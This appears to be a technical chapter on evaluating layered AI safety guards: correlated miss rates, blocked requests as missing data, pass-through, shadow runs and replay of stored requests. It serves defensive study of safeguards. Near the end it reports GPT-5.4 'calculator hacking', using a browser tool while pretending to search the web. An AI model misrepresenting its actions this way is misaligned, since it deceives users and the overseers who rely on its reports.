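If nobody has tested two guards together, multiplying their miss rates gives a sound estimate of their combined miss rate only if their errors are independent. This means that guard B is no more likely to miss a request that guard A has missed than any other. If each guard misses 10% of harmful requests, the multiplication gives a combined miss rate of 1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this multiplication as the argument for defence in depth, the practice of protecting a system with several layers, and says that "nobody says what a layer is worth". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes a good case for having layers, arguing that no single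 safety technique is reliable enough alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two guards that check the same input:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If both guards miss 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% when ρ is 0, 4.6% when ρ is 0.4, and 10% when ρ is 1, in which case the second guard adds nothing.

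In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested guards on 560 agent actions that a guard should block. One guard was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of guards | Miss rates alone | Joint rate if independent | Joint rate measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

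Multiplying their separate miss rates accurately predicted how often the rules and a judge would both miss an action, but two judges missed nearly five times as many actions together as predicted. Using judges from different companies helped little. Some of the correlation between judges' misses probably arises because certain actions are hard for any judge to recognise, but Yang's estimates of that share range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

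A guard's accuracy when used alone was also a poor guide to how much it added to other guards. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own misses by 20%, but caught nothing that the panels of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions when used alone, but caught two or three of the actions that each panel had missed. These figures count an action that a guard refers to a human as a miss. One judge's miss rate was 9.8% by this method, but 1.4% if referrals counted as catches.

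Yang reports that the tests found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but does not claim that they are independent. A lack of correlation also does not make a guard useful. On actions involving cloud services and similar systems, the original rules missed 53%, so they would let through about half of what a judge missed. The tests also did not include an attacker who adapted to the guards.

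The Jev experiment also lets us check whether a guard's misses are independent of the model's own refusals. The input guard missed 22 of the 720 harmful prompts. Without a guard, the model answered 73.2% of the 720, so if misses and refusals were independent, it should have answered about 16 of the 22. It answered 17, which is close, but 22 prompts are too few to show that the errors are independent in general.

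Multiplying two guards' miss rates is wrong when the first guard decides which exchanges the second one sees. In Anthropic's two-stage design, the second classifier can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe scored too low to pass on. Cunningham and colleagues found less overlap between the errors of the probe and a separate classifier than between those of two separate classifiers. This helps when the system combines their scores, but only for exchanges that reach the second stage.

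When a second stage checks only what the first flags, both must flag a harmful exchange for it to be caught, so their catch rates multiply. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, a system card from July 2025, reports a recall of 96.0% for a classifier that picks out conversations about biology and 83.8% for a monitor that then looks for dangerous ones. The product, about 80%, isn't the system's recall, because OpenAI tested the classifier on a sample meant to resemble ordinary traffic and the monitor on deliberately difficult cases, including some that an earlier version had missed.

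Guards can also change each other's results. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a small open model protected by six safeguards, some of which alter the prompt or the model's instructions. Judging by tests of each safeguard alone, 47% of the harmful requests should have got past all six, but 57% did when the six were used together.

A similar effect appeared on harmless prompts after a seventh safeguard was added. When the seven were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one safeguard. Running together, they refused 83, the same 60 plus 23 that none had refused alone. Once one safeguard rewrites a prompt, the next evaluates a different text, so even a complete set of separate verdicts on the original prompts wouldn't have predicted those 23 refusals.

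## Why blocked requests are missing data

The invented service's log has no answers to the 1,200 requests its input guard blocked, and the harm the guard prevented depends on what those answers would have been.

### Two services with the same log

Suppose two companies run the invented service with the same guard and the same 100,000 requests. One uses the compliant model, which would answer all 800 blocked harmful requests, and the other uses the strict model, which would refuse them all. If both models give the same answers to the 98,800 requests that pass, including 80 harmful answers, the two logs are identical.

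The general argument goes like this:

1. The guard blocks every request that scores above its threshold.
2. The model writes no answer to a blocked request.
3. Two services can therefore have the same log even if their models would have treated the blocked requests differently.
4. Anything an analyst calculates from the log will come out the same for both.
5. So no calculation from the log alone can show how many harmful answers the guard prevented.

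The argument doesn't apply if either of the first two statements is false. For instance, when a guard runs in parallel with the model, the model may generate the start of an answer before the guard blocks the request, and the service could keep that partial answer.

Two models could come fairly close to agreeing on every request that passes the guard and disagreeing on every harmful one it blocks. A developer could produce such a pair by training one of them to refuse blatant requests, which are the ones a guard is most likely to catch. Less extreme differences are also missing from the log. A model that would answer 200 of the 800 blocked requests leaves the same log as one that would answer 300.

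More traffic doesn't help either. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision from identification problems, which persist however large the sample gets. With ten times the traffic, each company's log would contain 12,000 blocks, and the logs would still match.

### The argument in symbols

Statisticians describe this kind of problem with *potential outcomes*, meaning what would happen in a single case under each possible decision. For each request:

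- **X** is the text of the request.
- **s(X)** is the guard's score, and **τ** is the threshold, here 0.9.
- **B** is 1 if the guard blocks the request, which it does whenever s(X) > τ, and 0 otherwise.
- **Y(0)** is 1 if the user would receive a harmful answer with the request let through, and 0 otherwise.
- **Y(1)** is the same thing with the request blocked. It is always 0, because the stock refusal is harmless.
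- **Y** is what actually happened: 1 if the user received a harmful answer, and 0 otherwise.

The log contains X and B, and reviewers can work out Y by judging the delivered answers. When a request passes, Y equals Y(0). When the guard blocks it, Y equals Y(1), which is 0 whatever the model would have written. The share of requests that would lead to a harmful answer without the guard is

P(Y(0) = 1) = P(Y(0) = 1, B = 0) + P(Y(0) = 1, B = 1)

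The part for passed requests (B = 0) is 80 in 100,000. From the log, we can tell only that the part for blocked requests (B = 1) is at most 1,200 in 100,000, because the guard blocked that many requests.

A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of the kind logged would determine it. The part for passed requests is identifiable, but the part for blocked requests isn't, so the total isn't either. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity "partially identified" if the data are compatible with more than one value. The total here fits that definition, since it could be anything from 80 to 1,280 in 100,000.

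### Why "missing at random" is not enough

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that made data go missing. His central condition is that the data are *missing at random*, which means roughly that among cases with the same recorded information, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* describes a stricter condition, "missing completely at random", in which every case has the same chance of going missing.

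The hypothetical guard satisfies the weaker condition because it uses only the text of the request, which is in the log, and never receives an answer. If it also used earlier messages in the conversation, which would affect the answer too, the log would have to include those messages for the condition to hold.

Even if an analyst assumes that the model would treat a blocked request just as it treats passed requests with the same text, there are no such passed requests to compare, because the guard blocks that text every time. The analyst also needs *positivity*, the condition that every kind of request has some chance of passing the guard, or P(B = 0 | X) > 0 for every X. That probability is zero for a request that scores 0.95.

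Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, prove a result that fits this situation closely. An abstaining classifier is a program that labels things, such as images, but can decline when it is unsure. Their "counterfactual score" is how well the classifier would do on average if it could never decline. They show that this score is identifiable if the test data are independent of the training data, which makes the hidden predictions missing at random, and if the classifier has at least a small chance of answering on every input. In the notation above, their formula becomes

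P(Y(0) = 1) = E[P(Y = 1 | B = 0, X)]

The analyst estimates how often passed requests of each kind lead to harm, then averages those rates over all requests, including the blocked ones. If the guard always blocks some kind of request, the analyst has no data for estimating its rate. Similarly, Choe and colleagues write that classifiers that abstain by a fixed rule "can perform arbitrarily poorly" on the inputs they decline.

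In one of the paper's simulations, abstaining made the accuracy gap between two classifiers look smaller than it was. They were right on 86% and 81% of the cases they answered. When the predictions they withheld were also counted, their accuracy was 86% and 74%, because the worse classifier had declined many of the cases it would have got wrong. Each classifier had at least a 20% chance of answering any input, so the method could recover the true gap.

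An estimate can also be right by luck. In another test, Choe and colleagues compared two image classifiers that abstained at fixed thresholds, which violates positivity. The classifiers made the same underlying predictions, so the true difference between their scores was zero, and the estimated range of −0.005 to 0.018 included zero. The estimate was right only because the two had declined similar images and would have scored about equally well on them. The researchers could check this because they had the hidden predictions, but a company with only a log couldn't tell a lucky estimate from a bad one.

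They want regulators to make vendors reveal a small share of hidden predictions, much as random pass-through would reveal what happens after some requests that a guard would otherwise block. They worry partly that vendors can benefit from abstaining, and cite a US investigation of 16 incidents in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash.

### Bounds for the invented service

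The log can at least limit the possibilities, and a reviewer can narrow them by reading the stored requests.

| What the reviewer does | What the reviewer learns | Harmful answers without any guard |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the delivered answers and counts the blocks | 80 harmful answers and 1,200 blocks | 80 to 1,280 |
| Also reads the blocked requests | 800 of the 1,200 were harmful | 80 to 880 |
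| Also samples the requests that passed | About 200 more were harmful | 80 to 880 |

Reading the 1,200 blocked requests shows that 800 of them, or 67%, were harmful. This share is the guard's *precision*. Reading them also lowers the upper bound, because harmless requests never lead to harmful answers in this example. Sampling the passed requests then gives the guard's recall, which is 800 of 1,000 harmful requests, or 80%.

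Knowing the guard's recall doesn't narrow the range in the last row, which stays at 80 to 880, because the remaining uncertainty is about how the model would have responded to the blocked requests. At the lower end, the model would have refused all 800 blocked harmful requests, and at the upper end it would have answered them all. The true number is 280, but the log contains no evidence for 280 over 500. Based on the log alone, the guard could have cut harmful answers by anything from 0% to 91%, and the actual reduction is 71%.

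The range looks fairly narrow, at 0.08% to 0.88% of all traffic. Its width equals the share of traffic made up of blocked harmful requests, so the range widens when the guard blocks more of them.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* warns that worst-case bounds are often of little practical interest because they often include zero effect, as this one does. Manski thinks researchers should report them anyway, because scientists who want people to trust what they know should be honest about what they don't. A company's report of "between 0 and 800 harmful answers prevented" would be unimpressive but true, unlike a report of "1,200 harms prevented".

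### Bail, loans and biopsies

Courts and lenders have the same problem. In 2017, *The Selective Labels Problem* named it, using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them, so this outcome is missing for defendants who were detained.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the problem as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. The company wanted to know whether an AI system could make better decisions than its loan officers. He could check whether people had repaid if the officers had accepted them and the system rejected them, but not if the system accepted people the officers had rejected, because those people had never received a loan.

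Guards have the same asymmetry, so a log is much better evidence for tightening a guard than for loosening one. If the invented service considers lowering its threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, the log already contains answers to the requests that score between the two, so a reviewer can count how many harmful answers the change would have stopped and how many harmless ones it would have withheld. If the service considers raising the threshold to 0.95, the log has no answers to the requests the guard would start to let through.

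Learning only from accepted cases can also make a system worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. Their example can be read as a lender with two groups of applicants. Everyone would repay, but the lender's current model favours a group that makes up only 10% of applicants, so the lender approves only that group. They all repay, and retraining on those loans makes the model favour them as strongly as it can. With complete data, the model would have learned to treat both groups alike. A team that retrained its guard only on answers that got through could make the guard worse in the same way.

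Judges are also harder to study because they may act on things that nobody recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only ranges for such cases, unless it assumes that outcomes are missing at random and that every case has some chance of selection, in which case it obtains exact values. A guard is easier to study in this respect because the company can record everything the guard reads.

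In medicine, data are usually missing for the patients a test clears rather than those it flags. Doctors often order a biopsy only after an abnormal scan, so they know little about disease in patients whose scans looked normal. This is called *verification bias*, and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that it makes a test's sensitivity (the medical name for recall) look too high.

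Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients:

| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among those biopsied | Estimated diseased in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. Across all 500 patients, it caught an estimated 67 of about 117 cases, or 57%. This correction is possible only because 40 patients with normal scans also had biopsies, and it is sensitive to small changes in their results. If those biopsies had found two diseased patients instead of five, the estimate would have been 77%, and with one it would have been 87%.

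A guard team that reads only blocked requests makes the same mistake as the doctors, because it never sees the harmful requests that the filter let through. Sampling the passed requests fixes this, but the resulting recall estimates can be just as unstable. On the invented service, only about two in every 1,000 passed requests are harmful. A reviewer who sampled 1,000 would estimate recall at 89% after finding one harmful request, 80% after finding two and 73% after finding three. A larger sample would make the recall estimate more stable, but it would not change the range of 80 to 880.

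The guard's reviewer has two advantages over the lender and the doctor. The reviewer can read a blocked request and usually tell whether it was harmful, whereas a rejected application doesn't reveal whether the applicant would have defaulted, and a normal scan doesn't rule out disease. The reviewer can also run the model again on the stored request, which a lender can't do with a borrower. This replay produces evidence that the log didn't contain, so it gets around the argument above without refuting it.

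### Extrapolating from requests that passed

An engineer might object that the log already shows how the model handles harmful requests, because the guard missed 200 of them. The model answered 80 of those, or 40%. At that rate, the model would have answered 320 of the 800 requests the guard blocked.

The true number is 200, or 25%. Blocked requests are probably more blatant than those the filter misses, so they are easier for the model to refuse, like the AdvBench prompts in the Jev experiment.

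It would be better to use only requests that scored just below the threshold. Economists call this approach *regression discontinuity*. A request that scores 0.89 is probably much like one that scores 0.91, so the answer to the first is a reasonable guide to how the second would have been answered. This could help a company decide whether to raise its threshold slightly.

Comparing requests just above and below the cutoff reveals little about a request that scores 0.99, and a confident guard may score most of its blocked requests that high. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) states that researchers can't learn about effects arbitrarily far from a cutoff without further assumptions. *Extrapolating Away from the Cutoff in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) lists such assumptions, which limit how much the unseen outcomes can vary and yield a range instead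 of a single figure.

Suppose the reviewer of the invented service makes a simple assumption of this kind, that the model would answer blocked harmful requests no more often than missed ones. Then it would have answered at most 320 of the 800 blocked harmful requests, and the range for harmful answers without a guard shrinks from 80–880 to 80–400. That range contains the true number, but the reviewer can't confirm the assumption from the log. The assumption would fail if the guard gave its highest scores to jailbreak wording that also gets past the model's own training. In that case, relying on it would be what Manski calls "wishful extrapolation", which means extrapolating from untenable assumptions.

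### Borrowing a refusal rate from a benchmark

Another way to estimate the missing outcomes is to look up how often the model refuses harmful prompts in a public benchmark. If the published rate is 75%, the hypothetical service would estimate that its model would have answered 200 of the 800 blocked requests, which happens to be correct.

An estimate of how many answers a filter prevented depends on the choice of benchmark and might be badly wrong. In the Jev experiment, the same model's answer rates for blocked harmful prompts were 67% on AdvBench and 90% on XSTest. Applied to 800 requests, those rates give 537 and 720 prevented answers.

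*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) suggests weighting a model's failure rate in each category of harm by how common that category is in real use. This is a clear improvement for a service that gets many questions about fraud and few about explosives. But the weighting still assumes that the model refuses real fraud requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's fraud requests.

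*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls for an explicit "linking assumption" before anyone applies a benchmark result to a live service. It found measurable differences between the prompts in two main public benchmarks and ordinary chats. A guard's reviewer needs to compare benchmark prompts with blocked requests, which also differ from ordinary chats, and the paper acknowledges that a benchmark could be close to real attacks. Checking this would take a large collection of real attacks, and the paper identifies no public one. A company that stores its blocked requests has a private collection of the requests it wants to know about.

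The published rate may also include the guard's blocks if it was measured with the guard switched on, as Zhang and colleagues showed. Outsiders often can't switch the guard off. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because prompts flagged by its classifiers never reached the model, so they had no refusal rate to publish for those prompts.

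### Counting blocks over time

The number of blocked requests can change when somebody changes the filter, even if the requests stay the same. This makes the number hard to interpret for a company that may have given up on measuring prevented harm and only tracks whether blocks go up or down.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that many were harmless. On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules for what its biology classifier allows and retrained the classifier on them. In its tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The drop came from the new classifier and doesn't measure how many people wanted help with biology, or with biological weapons.

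Suppose a service had 10,000 biology fallbacks in July, and the new classifier would produce 1,500 for the same requests. If the number of requests doubled by September, the new classifier would produce 3,000 fallbacks. An analyst who used fallbacks to measure demand would report that demand had fallen 70% when it had doubled.

The change may well have increased demand. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. If some of them came back once the guard was loosened, the service would have received more biology requests while blocking fewer.

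Anthropic mainly wanted to let through everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and it still blocks work on virology, toxicology and molecular design. A block in September is therefore more likely to involve a dangerous subject than one in July. The guard could have prevented as much harm with 1,500 blocks as with 10,000.

The 85% cut comes from Anthropic's tests. *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (Constantin, 2026) omits this detail and reports the figure as a cut by Anthropic "across its products". A customer whose users mostly ask about toxicology might have seen hardly any change.

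The guards changed again within weeks. On September 1, Axios reported that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer. The biology figure may restate the August change. An analyst who read it as a second 85% cut would expect biology blocks to have fallen by almost 98% since June.

A chart of Fable 5's blocks from June to September would therefore combine counts from different guards. A service can avoid this by recording the guard's version with each verdict and comparing only months that used the same version. If it has kept the requests, it can also run one version on the requests from all the months it wants to compare.

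## Ways to estimate what blocked requests would have produced

A company that wants to know what its guard prevented needs evidence that isn't in its log. It can deliver answers to a few flagged requests, have the model answer flagged requests without delivering the answers, or rerun stored requests later. For the invented service, each method can come close to the true figure of 200 prevented answers. The methods differ in who bears the risk and in how much they reveal about what users would have done.

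### Letting a random share through

The payments company Stripe had this problem with Radar, its product that gives every payment a fraud score. Once Stripe blocks a payment, it can't find out whether the cardholder would have disputed it. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about Stripe's work, describes the simplest remedy, *random pass-through*, in which Stripe lets through a random 5% of the payments that Radar would have blocked. Each payment that gets through stands for 20, because Stripe blocks 19 similar ones for every one it allows.

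Manapat illustrates this with made-up numbers. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above the threshold of 50. Stripe lets 5,000 of them through, and 4,000 of those are fraudulent. Multiplying 4,000 by 20 gives an estimate of 80,000 fraudulent payments above the threshold. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below it, so Radar's recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

If the invented service passes 5% of its 1,200 flagged requests, it passes about 60, of which 40 are harmful and 20 harmless. The model refuses 30 of the harmful requests and answers the other 10, and those answers reach users. Each passed request represents 20 flagged ones, so multiplying 10 by 20 gives the correct estimate of 200 harmful answers. The service also gets its results sooner than Stripe, because a reviewer can read a chatbot's answer the same day, while Stripe has to allow about two months for disputes to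 come in.

Of the three methods, only pass-through lets the user receive the answer and respond to it, so the company can see whether someone who gets the first step of a recipe asks for the second. But the company can't learn from a 5% trial what would happen if it removed the guard altogether, since that might attract people who currently don't bother to try.

### The estimator and its error

Statisticians call a request's chance of getting a particular treatment its *propensity*, and the method of dividing by it *inverse-propensity weighting*. Li, Kim and Zitouni (2015), in *Toward Predicting the Outcome of an A/B Experiment for Search Relevance*, give the general formula for a search engine:

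v̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | qᵢ) / pᵢ] rᵢ

For a guard, the symbols mean:

- **n** is the number of requests, and **qᵢ** is the i-th request.
- **aᵢ** is what the service did with it, either pass or block.
- **pᵢ** is the chance the service had of doing that.
- **rᵢ** is 1 if the user received a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.
- **π(aᵢ | qᵢ)** is the chance that some other policy would have done the same thing.

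The analyst can estimate what would happen without a guard by using a policy that passes everything. Then π is 1 for each request that passed and 0 for each one the service blocked, so blocked requests have a weight of 0 and passed requests have a weight of 1/pᵢ. The 80 harmful answers to requests that the guard missed each have a weight of 1, and the 10 from the pass-through each have a weight of 20. This gives the correct total of 280.

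The estimate is right on average. A flagged request that would get a harmful answer adds its weight of 20 to the total with probability 0.05 and adds nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average. The other flagged requests always add 0. If 200 flagged requests would get harmful answers, the average total is 200.

On any particular day, though, the number of harmful answers that get through might be 6 or 14 instead of 10. One request's contribution has a variance of (1 − p)/p, which is 0.95/0.05, or 19. For 200 independent requests, the variance is 3,800 and the standard error is about 62. The estimate would usually fall between 80 and 320, which is still a wide range but much narrower than the 0 to 800 that the reviewer could get from the log.

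| Share of flagged requests let through | Harmful answers delivered, on average | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 141 |
| 5% | 10 | 62 |
| 20% | 40 | 28 |
| 50% | 100 | 14 |

With a pass-through, more traffic makes the estimate more accurate, which it didn't with the log alone. With ten times the requests and a 5% pass-through, the estimate would be 2,000 prevented answers with a standard error of about 195, or 10% instead of 31%. But the company would also deliver 100 harmful answers instead of 10. When the share let through is small, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of harmful answers delivered, so a more accurate estimate requires delivering more of them.

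The analyst also needs to know each request's chance of passing. Stripe logged it along with the score, the original decision and the final action. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes the same practice for choosing artwork, with Netflix recording the exact probability when it shows an image. If nobody recorded the probabilities, an analyst can train a model to predict the missing outcomes, as Malmir, Radwan and colleagues do for advertising at Meta in *Beyond IPS* (2026). They warn that such predictions can be biased when a new policy would show people different things from those in the log. A guard that has always blocked a certain kind of request is an extreme case of this.

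Li and colleagues suggest an easier source of variation. A search engine changes over time, so the same query gets different results in different months, and they treat these differences as if they were random. If a company lowered its guard's threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 in March, its February log has answers to requests that it now blocks. But the requests and the model may have changed in March too.

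### Varying the chance with the score

Stripe later made a payment's chance of passing depend on its score. It let through more of the payments that scored just above 50 and almost none of those that scored 100, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Manapat compares this to a budget of $10,000 a month for fraud that the company deliberately allows, which it should spend mostly where Radar's scores are least certain.

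The formula still works, with a different weight for each payment. In Manapat's example, four payments got through:

| Score | Chance of passing | Weight | Fraudulent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | No |
| 65 | 0.2 | 5 | Yes |

The fraudulent payments have a total weight of 6. Blocking everything above 50 catches 5 of that 6, but it blocks a total weight of 9, so the other 4 is legitimate. Blocking above 62 would catch the same 5 and block no legitimate payments. Four payments are far too few to base a decision on, but with enough of them Stripe can use the same records to compare any number of thresholds, including ones it has never tried.

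Varying the chance of passing a flagged request doesn't always improve the estimate. Suppose the invented service divides its flagged requests into two groups by score. Without the guard, the lower-scoring group would produce 150 harmful answers and the higher-scoring group 50. If the service passes 10% of the lower-scoring group and 1% of the higher-scoring group, it delivers 15.5 harmful answers on average, and its estimate has a standard error of 79. Passing 7.75% of both groups would deliver the same average number of harmful answers but reduce the standard error to 49.

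The high scores make the estimate unstable. On about 60% of days, no harmful answer from the second group gets through, so the estimate leaves that group out. On other days, a single answer adds 100 to the total. Stripe had the same problem when it tracked Radar's precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, where the figures jumped whenever a payment with a huge weight entered or left.

A sliding scale makes sense if high-scoring requests would lead to worse harm, or if the company mainly wants to know whether to raise its threshold a little. The 10% rate helps with that decision because it gives better evidence about the lower-scoring group than a uniform 5% would. The service also delivers hardly any answers to the requests it scores as most dangerous.

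### Checking what a moderation system passed

Pinterest has applied the same weighting to content moderation. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores borderline posts for low quality. Posts with high scores go to human reviewers, and the rest pass automatically. Reviewers also check a random sample of the posts that passed, and Pinterest records each post's chance of selection. If that chance is 2%, each low-quality post in the sample counts as 50.

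In this case the missing information is about the posts that passed, so the extra checks take reviewers' time but don't expose users to anything new. With this method, Pinterest estimated that its new model could pass 42% of borderline posts automatically, up from 20%, while missing slightly fewer bad ones. Gao and colleagues also cap extreme weights, which makes the estimates steadier but can bias them.

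### When a company shouldn't let requests through

Stripe's mistakes cost money, which somebody can refund. If 100,000 requests is a day's traffic for the invented service, a 5% pass-through would deliver about 3,650 harmful answers a year. That might be acceptable for rude jokes or copied song lyrics, but not for instructions that could help someone build a biological weapon or replies that encourage a suicidal person. One such answer can do irreversible damage, and the company would have delivered it after its own guard had flagged the request.

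Anthropic broadly blocked biology questions at Fable 5's launch for the same reason. It wrote that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic", and letting some requests through at random would have defeated the purpose of the block.

A company can sometimes limit pass-through to requests that are probably safe. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of cybersecurity requests that its classifiers block even though they are likely harmless. Passing a few of these would show how many useful answers the margin withholds, but not how much harm Anthropic prevents by blocking the dangerous requests beyond it. Anthropic would also need a reliable way to exclude the rare dangerous request inside the margin.

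### Letting the model answer in the background

In a *shadow run*, the user gets the usual refusal while the model answers the flagged request in the background. On the invented service, the model would write 1,200 extra answers, an increase of about 1.2%. A reviewer would find 200 harmful answers, 600 refusals and 400 harmless answers, and no user would have received any of them. The stored answers in the Jev experiment by Cognetti and Krishnamachari served the same purpose for benchmark prompts.

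Unlike a 5% pass-through, a full shadow run shows which blocks mattered, and it has no error from sampling requests. If 1,200 answers are too many to judge, the service can run the model on a random 20% of the blocked requests. The standard error is then 28, the same as for a 20% pass-through, but nobody receives the 40 harmful answers that the pass-through would deliver.

Grading the answers is likely to be the main source of error. Suppose 200 of 1,200 answers are harmful, and an automated grader misses 10% of those and wrongly marks 5% of the other 1,000 as harmful. It will report 230 harmful answers, of which 180 are correct and 50 are not. People can check a sample to correct the count.

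The company also has to keep the harmful answers at least long enough to judge them. With an agent, it has to prevent real effects too. If a flagged request asks the agent to delete a folder, the company has to intercept the deletion in the shadow run and simulate the tool's reply. The rest of the run then depends on how realistic that reply is.

People can't reply to an answer they never saw, so a shadow run can't show whether the 200 people would have left, asked for more or tried the instructions.

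### Trying out a new guard

A company can run a new guard on live traffic without letting it block anything. AWS's detect mode for Bedrock works this way. Users still get their answers, so a reviewer can judge both the requests the guard would have blocked and the answers it would have withheld.

Shadow runs also work when guards overlap. The company can run guard B in the background on the requests that guard A blocks. If B checks answers, the company must also run the model in the background so that B has an answer to check.

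A trial in which a new guard flags messages without blocking them can overcount the messages it would block in use. Suppose the guard flags the third message in a conversation, then the fourth and fifth, which continue the same subject. If it had blocked the third, the user might never have sent the other two.

*SafeMCP* (2026) points out that researchers can use recordings of past agent runs to test a new guard that only stops the agent, because stopping just ends the recording earlier. A guard that suggests a safer action or removes a tool changes what the agent does next, so researchers have to test it on live runs. Even for a guard that only stops agents, a recording can't show how a user would have reacted to the stop.

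### How often Anthropic's guards refuse real traffic

Anthropic's papers on its Constitutional Classifiers include some of the few published refusal rates for guards on production traffic:

| Guard | Evidence | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | Claude.ai traffic | Refused about 44% |
| Improved version of the prototype, 2025 | Claude.ai traffic | Wrongly refused about 1.74% |
| Chemical weapons version, 2025 | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | Raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points |
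| Final version, 2026 | A month of live traffic, without blocking | Would have refused 0.05% |

Sharma and colleagues built the prototype to resist attacks and accepted a very high refusal rate of 44% on Claude.ai conversations. That figure is too high to be mistaken for the share of conversations about weapons. The other figures are easier to misread because they are small enough to look like rates of misuse.

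The 0.38-point increase amounts to 19 of the 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic said at the time that it wasn't statistically significant. The paper gives separate error bars for each system's refusal rate. If the systems processed the same 5,000 conversations, as the description suggests, comparing each conversation with and without the guard would be more sensitive, because a guard can add refusals but can't undo the model's own.

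The paper describes the 0.38 points as refusals on production traffic, while Anthropic's later announcement describes them as refusals of harmless queries. The two rates are probably close, because few people ask a chatbot about chemical weapons. But the second description treats all of these refusals as mistakes, which would require someone to have checked that the conversations were harmless.

For the 2026 figure, Cunningham and colleagues ran the final guard in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. They compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which would be a cut of almost 90%. But their table lists the older design at 0.073%, so the final guard lowered that rate by only about a third. Two intermediate designs had even lower rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final guard resisted attacks better and took far less computation.

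None of these rates measures how much harm the guards prevented. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5's fallbacks, at most 5% of sessions, doesn't measure it either. Tech Jacks Solutions objected that Anthropic gave the 5% figure without a false-positive rate.

### Replaying stored requests

A company that didn't plan ahead can still *replay* blocked requests by sending them to the model later without the guard. The invented service could do this with its 1,200 flagged requests after an incident, if it had kept them. A customer who reaches the model only through a provider's guarded service may not be able to replay requests, because the guard will probably block them again.

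OpenAI uses replay to predict how new models will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real ChatGPT conversations, remove everything after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. They count how often it misbehaves and compare that rate with the rate in real traffic after the release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, but some were wrong by a factor of about ten or more.

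The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool to do sums while pretending to search the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The results should have matched the real ones but often didn't. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the live service rather than changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

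A faithful replay therefore needs more than the text of the request:

| What to store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | A newer model may refuse something the old one would have answered |
| The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions | The model may not know it was supposed to discuss only travel |
| The earlier conversation, with any attached files | "Now do the second step" means nothing by itself |
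| Tool results and retrieved documents | A web search today returns different pages |
| Sampling settings | The answers may vary more, or less, than they did originally |

OpenAI had to leave out conversations with attached files because its system couldn't process them. Tool use is even harder to reproduce, since an agent may depend on hundreds of replies from programs whose state has since changed. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the tools and a third to distinguish real runs from simulated ones. The third model initially identified the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitator also had the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool replies and read-only access to network services.

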